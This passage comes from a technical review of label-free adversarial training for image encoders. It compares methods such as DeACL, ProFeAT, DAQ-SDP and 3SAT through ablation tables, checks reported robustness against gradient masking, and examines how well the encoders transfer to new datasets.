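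Results from teacher-student methods are harder to reconcile. When Zhang and colleagues applied SimCLR-style augmentation in the second stage of their method, DeACL, robust accuracy fell from 45.31% to 6.93% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But when Addepalli and colleagues strongly augmented the student's images in ProFeAT, robust accuracy under the GAMA attack rose by about two points and clean accuracy by more than four, with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100. Strongly augmenting the teacher's images as well made little difference.

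The two experiments used different transformations, datasets and networks, and any of these could explain the reversal. DeACL's strong augmentation included blurring and solarization, which inverts bright pixels. There is good evidence that strong augmentation harms ACL, but this doesn't hold for all label-free training.

### Telling pictures apart instead of classes

Because contrastive learning doesn't use labels, some of its negatives come from the same class as the positive pair. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 100 of the 1,022 negatives do. The loss pushes these false negatives away from the pair, although the later classifier needs images of the same class to be close together.

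Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that this spreads each class out and leaves many images near a class boundary, where a small change can move them across. They tested this on ordinary ResNet-50 networks, trained without attacks for 1,000 epochs. One network used supervised contrastive learning, which has nearly the same loss but uses labels to choose the positives and negatives. The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. The attack limit is only 1/255 because a larger one would break ordinary networks completely.

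| Training | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% |
| Contrastive without labels | 92.7% | 13.7% |

The contrastive network is almost 11 points more robust when labels are used to choose the pairs, so the contrastive loss itself isn't the problem. The network trained with labels also separates the classes better. Its average distance between images of different classes is 1.98 times the distance within a class, compared with 1.19 times for the network trained without labels. This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation.

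Gupta and colleagues then detected likely false negatives during training, without using labels, and removed them. This closed up to 68% of the robustness gap between ordinary contrastive and supervised networks. Adding the same step to RoCL and ACL improved them by about 5% on average, so false negatives also do some harm in adversarial training.

False negatives can't be the whole explanation, however. On CIFAR-100, only about ten of the 1,022 negatives are false, yet ACL is 7.6 points behind supervised training, almost as far as on CIFAR-10. As a share of the supervised score, the gap is larger on CIFAR-100, about a third compared with a fifth on CIFAR-10.

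Methods without negatives give mixed evidence. Among ordinary ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues measured 17.34% robust accuracy for BYOL, 16.16% for supervised training and 4.41% for SimCLR, under AutoAttack at 0.25/255. This fits their argument because BYOL uses no negatives, although the networks also differ in other parts of their training. But when Zhang and colleagues compared teachers for DeACL, the student reached 44.14% robust accuracy with BYOL, 45.31% with SimCLR and 46.29% with MoCo v2, another contrastive method.

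Attacked views may cause a related problem that *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) calls "identity confusion", in which attacked views of different pictures draw the original pictures together. The proposed remedy is to treat attacked views either as weaker positives or as especially hard negatives.

#### Training on clusters

The second phase of DynACL++ tries to replace the task more directly by training the encoder on cluster pseudo-labels, since sorting pictures by cluster is closer to sorting them by class. When Luo and colleagues added this phase to plain ACL, robust accuracy rose from 37.62% to 43.24%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.32% to 77.40%.

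This intervention changes more than the task. The phase replaces the contrastive loss with TRADES, which researchers normally run on weakly augmented images. If Luo and colleagues did the same, some of the 5.6 points may come from weaker augmentation. A cleaner test would keep ACL's strong augmentation while training on clusters.

Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite, adding a contrastive term with negatives to DeACL's second stage. Robust accuracy fell from 45.31% to 34.18% and clean accuracy from 80.17% to 72.19%. The negatives, which push images apart, weren't needed to prevent collapse because the student already had the teacher's features as targets.

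### A teacher trained for another task

DeACL's second stage uses no negatives, but its student copies a SimCLR teacher that was trained to tell images apart. Addepalli and colleagues argue that the teacher's last layers mostly hold information useful for that task, and that their information about classes is weaker. A student that matches these features as closely as possible reproduces the dominant information and may lose more of the class information.

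To fix this, they give the student a projection head during training, as SimCLR does, and discard it before the linear probe. The loss compares the head's output with the teacher's features, so the encoder's own features can differ from them.

Addepalli and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the teacher and adding a head. They used WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 for both teacher and student, and trained some students with attacks and others without. In these tests, the head started from random weights and was trained along with the student.

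| Student training | Teacher | Head | Teacher clean | Student clean | Student robust, GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SimCLR | no | 70.85% | 64.90% | – |
| Ordinary | supervised | no | 80.86% | 80.40% | – |
| Ordinary | supervised, poorly trained | no | 69.96% | 71.73% | – |
| Ordinary | SimCLR | yes | 70.85% | 73.14% | – |
| Adversarial | SimCLR | no | 70.85% | 50.71% | 24.63% |
| Adversarial | TRADES | no | 59.88% | 54.86% | 27.17% |
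| Adversarial | SimCLR | yes | 70.85% | 57.51% | 24.10% |

In ordinary training, there is strong evidence that a teacher's training objective matters, and not just its accuracy. A student lost six points of clean accuracy relative to a SimCLR teacher but only half a point relative to a supervised one. Because the supervised teacher was also more accurate, Addepalli and colleagues trained a deliberately less accurate supervised teacher. Its accuracy was slightly below SimCLR's, but its student scored almost seven points higher than SimCLR's student.

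In adversarial training, the comparison is harder to interpret. Replacing the SimCLR teacher with a TRADES teacher raises the student's clean accuracy by 4.2 points and its robust accuracy by 2.5, even though the TRADES teacher is 11 points less accurate on clean images. But the TRADES teacher was trained both with labels and against attacks, so the student's gain in robustness could come from copying features that were already robust. Separating the effects of labels and adversarial training would require an ordinary supervised teacher or a robust teacher trained without labels, and the experiment includes neither.

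The head raises clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51%, but the attack changes all of the additional correct predictions, and robust accuracy falls by half a point. Copying the teacher too closely therefore explains much of DeACL's low clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but not its low robustness.

The head works roughly as intended, lowering the cosine similarity between the adversarially trained student's features and the teacher's from 0.78 to 0.18. Addepalli and colleagues found that training the student to match the class scores of a linear classifier fitted on the teacher helps in a similar way. Without a head, this raised the student's clean accuracy from 50.71% to 54.48%, although robust accuracy fell to 23.20%. The gain in clean accuracy fits the nearest-neighbour results for DeACL, which also suggested that its features hold class information that an ordinary linear probe misses.

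#### The head in the complete method

ProFeAT itself uses the teacher's frozen SimCLR head on both networks instead of a new one. Removing this head from the complete method, which includes strong augmentation and a modified attack, lowers clean accuracy from 61.05% to 55.35% and raises robust accuracy from 27.41% to 27.86%. The simpler test showed the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

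Several variants fail or do worse:

- A single linear layer as the head gives no benefit, with 53.35% clean accuracy.
- When both networks share a head that keeps learning, its outputs collapse and clean accuracy stays at 53.43%.
- A frozen SimCLR head on the student alone gives 40.43% clean and 22.23% robust accuracy.
- A new, trainable head on the student alone gives 63.07% clean and 26.57% robust accuracy, which is more accurate than ProFeAT but less robust.

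Addepalli and colleagues expected the best results from copying the teacher only after the head and penalizing the effects of attacks only on the encoder's features. The resulting network had 59.72% clean accuracy and 1.38% robust accuracy. With larger penalties, robust accuracy stayed below 8%, and at the largest, the features collapsed and clean accuracy fell to 8.23%. ProFeAT therefore applies both parts of the loss to both the encoder's features and the head's output.

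Zhang and colleagues had already tried a head in DeACL's second stage and rejected it. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered robust accuracy from 45.31% to 42.48% and clean accuracy from 80.17% to 78.80%. Only the drop in robust accuracy agrees with ProFeAT's ablations. A head may help only when the student is large enough to copy the teacher closely, or only on some datasets.

### Overfitting to the training pictures

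Zhang, Tang and Cao, who developed DAQ-SDP, compared DeACL's robust accuracy on training and test images. A ResNet-34 trained with DeACL on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 75.59% of training images under PGD attack but only 56.55% of test images, a gap of 19 points. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 52.98% and 30.68%, a gap of 22 points. The researchers suspected that the training images were too uniform and that the training did too little to discourage overfitting.

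Heavy overfitting doesn't explain why label-free training does worse than supervised training, because supervised training also overfits heavily, as Schmidt and colleagues found with their wide network. Reducing overfitting may therefore improve both without changing the difference between them.

DAQ-SDP has one remedy for each suspected problem. The strongly augmented images add variety, and the teacher supplies target features for them. Weight perturbation, which shifts the student's weights before each update, discourages overfitting. It starts late in training because making the task harder earlier could keep the student from learning good features.

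The ablation uses ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean | Robust, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 51.44% | 30.68% |
| With strongly augmented pictures, shared batch normalization | 52.27% | 31.56% |
| With strongly augmented pictures, separate batch normalization | 52.67% | 32.11% |
| With weight perturbation | 51.56% | 32.37% |
| With both remedies (DAQ-SDP) | 53.54% | 33.09% |

Each remedy helps on its own, but the half-point benefit of separate batch normalization is uncertain because the scores are averages over five runs, in which robust accuracy varied by up to 0.35 points either way. Under AutoAttack, the two remedies together add 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gain is only 0.5 points when the teacher is trained by SimSiam, a label-free method that uses no negative examples.

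Most of the overfitting remains. The gap between training and test robustness falls from 19.0 to 16.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 22.3 to 17.6 on CIFAR-100. About half of the CIFAR-100 reduction comes from lower accuracy on the training images, which doesn't make the network more robust on new ones.

#### Weight decay

A much simpler setting has a larger effect. Weight decay limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Zhang and colleagues varied it in DeACL's second stage, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

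| Weight decay | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 81.88% | 34.77% |
| 0.0001 | 80.21% | 43.26% |
| 0.0005 | 80.17% | 45.31% |
| 0.001 | 78.24% | 43.07% |
| 0.005 | 55.76% | 24.80% |

The best weight decay, 0.0005, is also the usual one for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. RoCL and ACL use 0.000001, which is customary in contrastive learning. In DeACL, using 0.0005 instead of 0.000001 raises robust accuracy by 10.5 points, more than the full gap between ACL and supervised training.

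This result means that a comparison between a label-free method and a supervised one can partly reflect how each was tuned. It doesn't show that ACL needs only a higher weight decay, because Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain ACL with one, and the higher value might damage its contrastive learning. DynACL also keeps most of ACL's training settings and still reaches 45.04%.

### Network size

DeACL nearly matches or slightly beats TRADES on ResNet-18, depending on the teacher, but falls behind on WideResNet-34-10 because it gains much less from the larger network. Addepalli and colleagues offer two reasons. A larger student can copy the teacher more exactly, including features that serve only the teacher's task. Larger networks also need more varied training data, and DeACL's mild augmentation provides little. ProFeAT uses its head to address the first problem and strong augmentation to address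 the second.

ProFeAT's lead over DeACL grows with network size. On CIFAR-100, its lead in clean accuracy is 1.9 points with ResNet-18, 6.0 with ResNet-50 and 8.2 with WideResNet-34-10. Its leads in robust accuracy are 0.7, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Larger students copying their teachers too closely would produce this pattern, but ProFeAT adds both the head and the augmentation, so the results don't show which one larger networks need. A direct test would add the same head to DeACL at each size and measure how similar the student's features are to the teacher's.

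Copying does not easily explain the results of DynACL++, which has no separately trained teacher yet loses a point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when moved from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10. Its developers worked with ResNet-18, so their settings may be poorly suited to the larger network.

There is somewhat better evidence that network size determines whether strong augmentation helps. DAQ-SDP improves accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 but not on ResNet-18. Zhang, Tang and Cao found that adding one strongly augmented view lowered ResNet-18's clean training accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.45% to 52.78%. A network that can't fit its existing training images well gains little from harder ones. This may also partly explain why strong augmentation did so much damage in DeACL's ResNet-18 experiments but helped ProFeAT on a network four times as large.

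### How far the effects overlap

If the causes were independent, fixing two of them together would improve accuracy by the sum of their separate gains. We can check this in three of the studies, which trained networks with each of two changes separately and with both together. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the method without either change.

| Changes | Accuracy | First change alone | Second change alone | Sum | Both together |
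|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL: DynACL's schedule; training on clusters | robust, AutoAttack | +7.42 | +5.62 | +13.04 | +8.84 |
| | clean | −1.91 | −1.92 | −3.83 | +0.49 |
| DeACL: ProFeAT's head; strong augmentation of the student's pictures | robust, GAMA | +0.38 | +2.47 | +2.85 | +2.23 |
| | clean | +4.76 | −0.07 | +4.69 | +9.11 |
| DeACL: DAQ-SDP's augmentation; weight perturbation | robust, PGD-20 | +1.43 | +1.69 | +3.12 | +2.41 |
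| | clean | +1.23 | +0.12 | +1.35 | +2.10 |

In all three cases, the combined gain in robust accuracy is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, while the combined effect on clean accuracy is better than the sum of the separate effects. The shortfall in robust accuracy is large only for ACL. For the other two pairs it is less than a percentage point, which is close to the variation between runs.

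Because these causes overlap, none accounts for a fixed share of the gap. Training on clusters adds 5.6 points of robust accuracy to ACL but only 1.4 to DynACL. Either cluster training mostly corrects damage that strong augmentation does in ACL, or it and DynACL's change make the same pictures easier to classify under attack. The division is clearer for ProFeAT, where the head accounts for most of the gain in clean accuracy and strong augmentation accounts for most of the gain in robustness. Augmentation also improves clean accuracy, but only when combined with the head or ProFeAT's modified attack.

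## Checks on reported robustness

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 encoder trained with DeACL classifies 53.95% of test images correctly under PGD-20, compared with 49.35% for a supervised TRADES encoder. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scores higher, with 47.60% compared with 45.31% for DeACL. PGD missed far more adversarial examples for DeACL than for TRADES, so a paper that reported only PGD results would overstate DeACL's robustness.

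### Gradient masking and weak training attacks

PGD fails where the gradient doesn't lead to a harmful change. Suppose the loss in some direction stays at 0.1 until the change reaches 6/255, then jumps to 3 at 7/255. The gradient in that direction is zero at the original picture, so it doesn't steer PGD toward the harmful change, even though that change is within the 8/255 limit. An attack that tries random changes can still find it.

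Adversarial training can produce a loss surface like this. Each weight update lowers the loss on the image the training attack found. The loss can fall because small changes no longer move the features much, as intended, or because the surface has become so irregular that the attack stops at a harmless image. The second outcome is more likely when the training attack is weak.

Gowal and colleagues tested how strong the training attack has to be for BYORL. They trained a double-width ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with each of eight attacks, then tested every network at 8/255 with the same strong set of attacks, including the gradient-free Square Attack.

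| Training attack | Steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5 | 85.26% | 1.05% |
| PGD | 10 | 81.44% | 37.88% |
| PGD | 20 | 80.29% | 42.58% |
| PGD | 40 | 79.60% | 43.41% |
| AutoPGD | 10 | 80.49% | 40.59% |
| AutoPGD | 20 | 80.53% | 43.27% |
| AutoPGD | 40 | 80.47% | 43.64% |
| AutoPGD | 60 | 80.69% | 43.64% |

The network trained with five steps has the highest clean accuracy and almost no robustness, so its training attack hardly constrained it. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. They conclude that label-free robust training is more prone to masking than supervised training and needs stronger attacks. But they don't report the five-step network's accuracy under a weak PGD attack. High accuracy would confirm masking, while low accuracy would mean the network never looked robust.

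As a separate check on their final models, they plotted the loss around four random test images, in the direction of the worst change PGD found and in a random direction. The loss surfaces were generally smooth, which is some evidence against gradient masking, though four images is a small sample.

Five attack steps are enough for other label-free methods. DynACL trains with five and still reaches 45.04% under AutoAttack, and ProFeAT lost less than a point when its designers cut the attack to two steps. This may be because these methods also train on clean images, whereas BYORL's online network trains only on attacked ones, but nobody has tested this. ASTrA, by Chhipa and colleagues, uses a second network to choose the attack's settings and trains it with a reward based on the contrastive loss.

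### PGD scores and AutoAttack scores

Addepalli and colleagues list both scores for most of the main methods. All of these are ResNet-18 encoders with standard linear probes, at 8/255.

| Encoder training | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Drop | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 49.35% | 47.60% | 1.75 | 26.22% | 23.14% | 3.08 |
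| AP-DPE | 18.22% | 16.07% | 2.15 | 6.23% | 4.17% | 2.06 |
| RoCL | 39.54% | 23.38% | 16.16 | 18.79% | 8.66% | 10.13 |
| ACL | 42.87% | 39.13% | 3.74 | 20.97% | 16.33% | 4.64 |
| AdvCL | 50.45% | 42.57% | 7.88 | 27.67% | 19.78% | 7.89 |
| DeACL, original teacher | 53.95% | 45.31% | 8.64 | 30.74% | 20.34% | 10.40 |
| DeACL, better teacher | 52.97% | 48.15% | 4.82 | 30.92% | 21.91% | 9.01 |
| ProFeAT | 49.55% | 47.02% | 2.53 | 27.95% | 22.61% | 5.34 |

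Under PGD-20, TRADES, a supervised method, ranks fifth of the eight methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, it ranks first on CIFAR-100 and second on CIFAR-10, where one label-free method beats it by half a point. PGD alone would therefore have made several label-free methods look more robust than supervised training on both datasets.

PGD results can also mislead someone tuning a method. On CIFAR-10, DeACL scores a point higher under PGD with its original teacher than with the better one, but almost three points lower under AutoAttack.

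RoCL has the largest drop on CIFAR-10. Using the higher AutoAttack score that Fan and colleagues report, the drop would be 11 points, which is still the largest.

Addepalli and colleagues interpret a large drop in accuracy from PGD-20 to AutoAttack as a sign of gradient masking. That is reasonable but not certain, because AutoAttack also tries nine wrong classes in turn and uses a second loss. PGD-20 may have had a good gradient but pushed the image towards a class it couldn't reach. The clearest sign of masking is Square Attack breaking images that gradient attacks can't, but the comparison gives only AutoAttack's combined score.

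*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes supervised ResNet-18 networks, trained with TRADES, that sometimes mask gradients too. Its experiments keep the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, a rule that can select a checkpoint because it masks gradients. Masking is easier to notice when a paper lists results for several attacks side by side, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does for supervised networks with PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and two others.

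### Attacks that go beyond AutoAttack

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness as well. RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack score wherever someone has found a stronger attack.

Attackers got around MeanSparse's blocked gradient by substituting an approximate one, a technique called BPDA. This lowered its robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. The robust accuracy of another network, which has a neural differential equation added to its final layers, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial images made for the network it was built on.

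Randomness can also cause robustness to be overestimated. The classifiers in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) use the features of a frozen diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, and involve no adversarial training. Extracting the features adds random noise, so an attacker's gradient is accurate for only one random draw. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that robust accuracy drops substantially under an attack that averages the gradient over many draws. With the noise fixed, a linear probe on diffusion features withstood small changes better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

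### 3SAT

Fang and colleagues make the strongest claim for label-free training in 3SAT, published in April 2025. They report 66.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adversarial full fine-tuning, and conclude that self-supervised adversarial training is the better way to make a model robust.

3SAT builds on BYOL, as BYORL does. Write $d(a,b)$ for BYOL's loss, which is 0 when the network's prediction for picture $b$ points the same way as the target vector for picture $a$. The 3SAT loss is

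$$L_{\text{3SAT}} = d(\tilde x^{+}, \tilde x) + s(t)\, d(x, x+\delta), \qquad s(t) = \max\!\Big(0, \frac{t-W}{K-W}\Big).$$

The first term is the standard BYOL loss on two strongly augmented views, $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x^{+}$. The second measures the distance between the unaugmented image $x$ and its attacked version, with the perturbation $\delta$ chosen by a five-step PGD attack to maximize that distance. As in TRADES, the first term teaches the network to distinguish images and the second penalizes changes under attack.

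The weight $s(t)$ on the attacked term is zero for the first $W$ epochs and then rises linearly to 1 at the last epoch, $K = 1{,}000$. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, $W$ is 0, so the weight rises from the start and reaches 0.5 at epoch 500. On CIFAR-100, $W$ is 200.

#### Results

The table compares 3SAT's CIFAR-10 scores with those of DynACL in the first three rows and DynACL++ in the last two. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

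| Classifier and labels | 3SAT robust | 3SAT clean | Earlier method, robust | Earlier method, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe, all labels | 49.73% | 89.14% | 45.04% | 77.41% |
| Adversarial linear probe, all labels | 54.81% | 88.23% | 45.72% | 72.87% |
| Full fine-tuning, all labels | 66.79% | 93.55% | 50.54% | 81.84% |
| Full fine-tuning, 1% of labels | 52.25% | 83.33% | 46.95% | 76.77% |
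| Full fine-tuning, 10% of labels | 60.64% | 90.11% | 48.56% | 78.34% |

With a standard linear probe, 3SAT reaches 28.04% robust and 57.89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, and 48.20% robust and 83.97% clean accuracy on STL-10. Pretraining took 14.28 hours on one RTX 3090, about half of DynACL's 29.4 hours, mainly because 3SAT attacks one image per step instead of two views. Pretraining used about 6,000 passes, counted the same way as for the other methods, which is still five times as many as TRADES.

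3SAT's linear-probe result is good but not extraordinary. Fang and colleagues compare it with the 45.17% reached by an extension of DynACL but leave out DeACL, which reaches 48.15% with the better teacher. 3SAT leads DeACL by 1.6 points in robust accuracy, though by nine points in clean accuracy. With 1% of the labels, 3SAT is about two points ahead of the best SNORD result.

Full fine-tuning is where 3SAT pulls far ahead, including of supervised networks with 18 layers:

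| Training | Additional pictures | Robust, AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with adversarial weight perturbation | none | 50.09% | 81.11% |
| Supervised, best on RobustBench without additional pictures | none | 52.48% | 85.71% |
| Supervised, the baseline that Fang and colleagues chose | 10 million generated | 55.54% | 84.59% |
| Supervised, best on RobustBench | 100 million generated | 58.50% | 87.35% |
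| 3SAT, then full fine-tuning | none | 66.79% | 93.55% |

The first row comes from *Robust Alignment* (2026), and the other supervised scores come from RobustBench. Fang and colleagues report that 3SAT leads the best supervised ResNet-18 by 11.25 points. RobustBench lists four 18-layer networks that score higher than the one they chose, and 3SAT leads the best of these by 8.3 points. The lead is 14.3 points against networks trained only on CIFAR-10, as 3SAT was.

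A robust accuracy of 66.79% would rank eleventh on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, regardless of network size. The ten higher entries all use a WideResNet-28-10 or a larger network, and at least 20 million generated images.

#### The explanation from Fang and colleagues

Fang and colleagues credit the unaugmented pictures, which are the kind that attackers alter. An original picture and its attacked version are also much more alike than two augmented views, so the loss term for attacked pictures is easier to reduce. When the team used augmented pictures in that term, it stayed high and training failed.

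The similarity has a drawback. If the attacked term has its full weight from the start, the encoder can satisfy it before it has learned useful features, and training collapses. The schedule is there to prevent this. On CIFAR-100, Fang and colleagues varied $W$:

| Epochs before the attacked term starts | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.06% | 24.96% |
| 200 | 57.89% | 28.04% |
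| 400 | 57.87% | 29.01% |
| 600 | 59.08% | 28.86% |
| 800 | 60.68% | 27.14% |

Training for 800 epochs without the attacked term and then 200 with it still gives 27.14%. The main CIFAR-100 result uses a 200-epoch delay, although a 400-epoch delay was more robust, so Fang and colleagues didn't simply report their best run.

They also dropped the separate batch-normalization parameters that ACL and DynACL use for clean and attacked images. A standard linear probe on CIFAR-10 gave 49.73% robust accuracy with shared parameters, compared with 38.42% using the separate parameters for attacked images and 15.61% using those for clean images. These experiments give some support to the design, but all of them use linear probes, and none explains why full fine-tuning adds so much.

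#### Grounds for scrutiny

Full fine-tuning raises 3SAT's robust accuracy by 17.1 points in 25 epochs. RoCL gained 18.9 points, but it started at 26% and ended at 45%. Of the seven encoders that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned, those that started above 40% gained at most 7.4 points, and none ended above 50.54%.

Of 3SAT's 16.3-point lead over DynACL after fine-tuning, 11.7 points come from higher clean accuracy and 4.5 from losing fewer correct predictions to the attack. 3SAT's clean accuracy of 93.55% is slightly above the 93.02% that Bunzel reports for an ordinary ResNet-18, even though adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy considerably. BYOL pretraining might offset some of that loss, but no other ResNet-18 discussed here comes close to its combination of clean and robust accuracy.

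BYORL's failure with a five-step attack is a weaker reason to doubt 3SAT's robustness. Both methods use BYOL's loss and can be trained with five steps of PGD, but BYORL compares an attacked view with a differently augmented one and has no clean term, while 3SAT compares a picture with itself and keeps BYOL's clean loss. More importantly, strong attacks exposed BYORL's failure immediately, and 3SAT's scores already come from AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so if 3SAT masks gradients, it must do so in a way that also defeats Square Attack.

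Fang and colleagues don't state the perturbation limit for AutoAttack or the loss for fine-tuning. Their comparison with published scores assumes a limit of 8/255, and a smaller limit would inflate every 3SAT score. Their results table also contains a copying error. It gives RoCL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an adversarial linear probe as 8.72%, which is its standard-probe score on CIFAR-100. The correct figure from Luo and colleagues is 29.69%. The error doesn't affect the 3SAT scores.

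Searches for 3SAT by name found no replication, released weights, adaptive attack or critique, and RobustBench didn't list it as of April 2026. The 66.79% therefore rests on one paper. That isn't evidence that the result is wrong, but a score so far from all the others needs independent confirmation.

#### Tests that would decide

Fang and colleagues link to a code repository. With trained weights, the first three of these tests would take little computation:

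1. **Repeat the evaluation.** Run the standard version of AutoAttack at 8/255 on all 10,000 test pictures and list the result of each of its four attacks. This would rule out a smaller limit or a mistake in the setup, and show whether Square Attack finds examples that the gradient attacks miss.
2. **Increase the limit.** At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time. If the measured robust accuracy stays well above that, the attack is failing.
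3. **Use stronger and borrowed attacks.** Run PGD with hundreds of steps and many random starts, give Square Attack more than its usual 5,000 queries, and try adversarial pictures made for other robust networks.
4. **Fine-tune other encoders in the same way.** Apply the exact fine-tuning procedure to DynACL, to an ordinary BYOL encoder and to random weights. If the BYOL encoder also gets close to 67%, the gain comes from ordinary pretraining and the fine-tuning procedure, and 3SAT's attacked term adds little.
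5. **Vary the training attack.** Pretrain 3SAT with 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, as Gowal and colleagues did for BYORL. Similar robust accuracy at every setting would show that five steps are enough for this loss.

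## Transfer to new datasets and tests of released encoders

Researchers have nearly always tested an encoder on the dataset they trained it on. A common argument for label-free training is that its features aren't tied to one set of classes, so one encoder can serve many tasks, which justifies its long pretraining. The argument holds only if supervised encoders transfer worse, since people can reuse those too.

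### BYORL and UAT-FT

Gowal and colleagues took a BYORL encoder and a UAT-FT network, both trained on CIFAR-10, and removed the UAT-FT network's final layer. They froze both and trained adversarial linear probes on them for CIFAR-100 and for STL-10 shrunk to CIFAR's image size. The table gives robust accuracy under their combination of AutoPGD, MultiTargeted and Square Attack, for three shares of the new dataset's labels. On either dataset, 1% of the labels is about five images per class.

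| New dataset | Attack limit | Encoder | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | BYORL | 24.18% | 36.30% | 37.28% |
| STL-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | UAT-FT | 23.47% | 36.52% | 37.79% |
| STL-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | BYORL | 33.85% | 53.23% | 57.88% |
| STL-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | UAT-FT | 37.71% | 42.16% | 53.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | BYORL | 5.28% | 10.12% | 14.82% |
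| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | UAT-FT | 2.18% | 4.88% | 7.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | BYORL | 10.09% | 22.51% | 28.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | UAT-FT | 3.68% | 10.80% | 14.43% |

Gowal and colleagues conclude that BYORL's features transfer much better. This is true on CIFAR-100, where BYORL is at least about twice as accurate as UAT-FT in every column. On STL-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the two methods are about equally accurate. Their scores there may be swapped, since another table in the paper lists 37.79% for BYORL, the figure given here for UAT-FT, but they differ by only half a point. Under $\ell_2$ attacks on STL-10, BYORL is more accurate than UAT-FT with 10% or more of the labels and less accurate with 1%. In those rows, 53.23% appears twice, which may be a copying error.

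Even BYORL, the better encoder, reaches only 14.82% on CIFAR-100, well below the roughly 23% that a supervised ResNet-18 reaches under AutoAttack when trained on CIFAR-100 directly. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge a large gap of this kind. The BYORL encoder also seems to have learned from extra data, because its scores match those of the encoder trained on 500,000 additional unlabelled images. If the UAT-FT network wasn't also trained on these images, they may explain part of BYORL's lead.

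BYORL's robustness transfers to new datasets without further adversarial training. With a linear layer trained only on clean images, its robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is 36.51% on STL-10 and 12.21% on CIFAR-100. Training that layer on adversarial examples adds only 1.3 and 2.6 points, respectively, so someone reusing the encoder can train on clean images with little loss of robust accuracy.

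### ProFeAT and TRADES

Addepalli and colleagues compared ProFeAT, DeACL and supervised TRADES on STL-10, using encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The first three columns of scores give accuracy on STL-10 under AutoAttack with standard linear probes. The last two give ProFeAT's lead over TRADES, in percentage points, on STL-10 and on the dataset used to train the encoders.

| Network and training dataset | TRADES | DeACL | ProFeAT | Lead on STL-10 | Lead on training dataset |
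|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22.26% | 30.71% | 30.95% | +8.69 | −0.58 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 19.54% | 16.25% | 20.55% | +1.01 | −0.53 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 30.49% | 28.43% | 31.65% | +1.16 | +0.36 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 11.26% | 13.49% | 19.46% | +8.20 | +1.09 |

In all four cases, ProFeAT does better relative to TRADES on STL-10 than on the original dataset. This is the best evidence that label-free training helps when an encoder is reused. The benefit is hard to predict, ranging from about one point to almost nine. On clean images, ProFeAT is ahead in three cases, by up to 9.6 points, and a point behind with the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

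These encoders are a poor choice for anyone who has STL-10's own unlabelled images. A ResNet-18 trained on those images with DynACL++ reached 47.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 16 points more than ProFeAT's ResNet-18 transferred from CIFAR-10. The two groups may have prepared the images differently, but the gap is large.

#### Fine-tuning on the new dataset

Addepalli and colleagues also fine-tuned the WideResNets with TRADES for 25 epochs on STL-10 and Caltech-101, then fitted new linear probes. Caltech-101 has 101 object classes and a background class, and the version they used has only 2,416 training images. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under the GAMA attack.

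| Training dataset | New dataset | TRADES robust | DeACL robust | ProFeAT robust | TRADES clean | DeACL clean | ProFeAT clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 32.78% | 28.34% | 36.04% | 64.58% | 61.65% | 74.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 31.01% | 30.00% | 31.23% | 64.22% | 60.89% | 68.77% |
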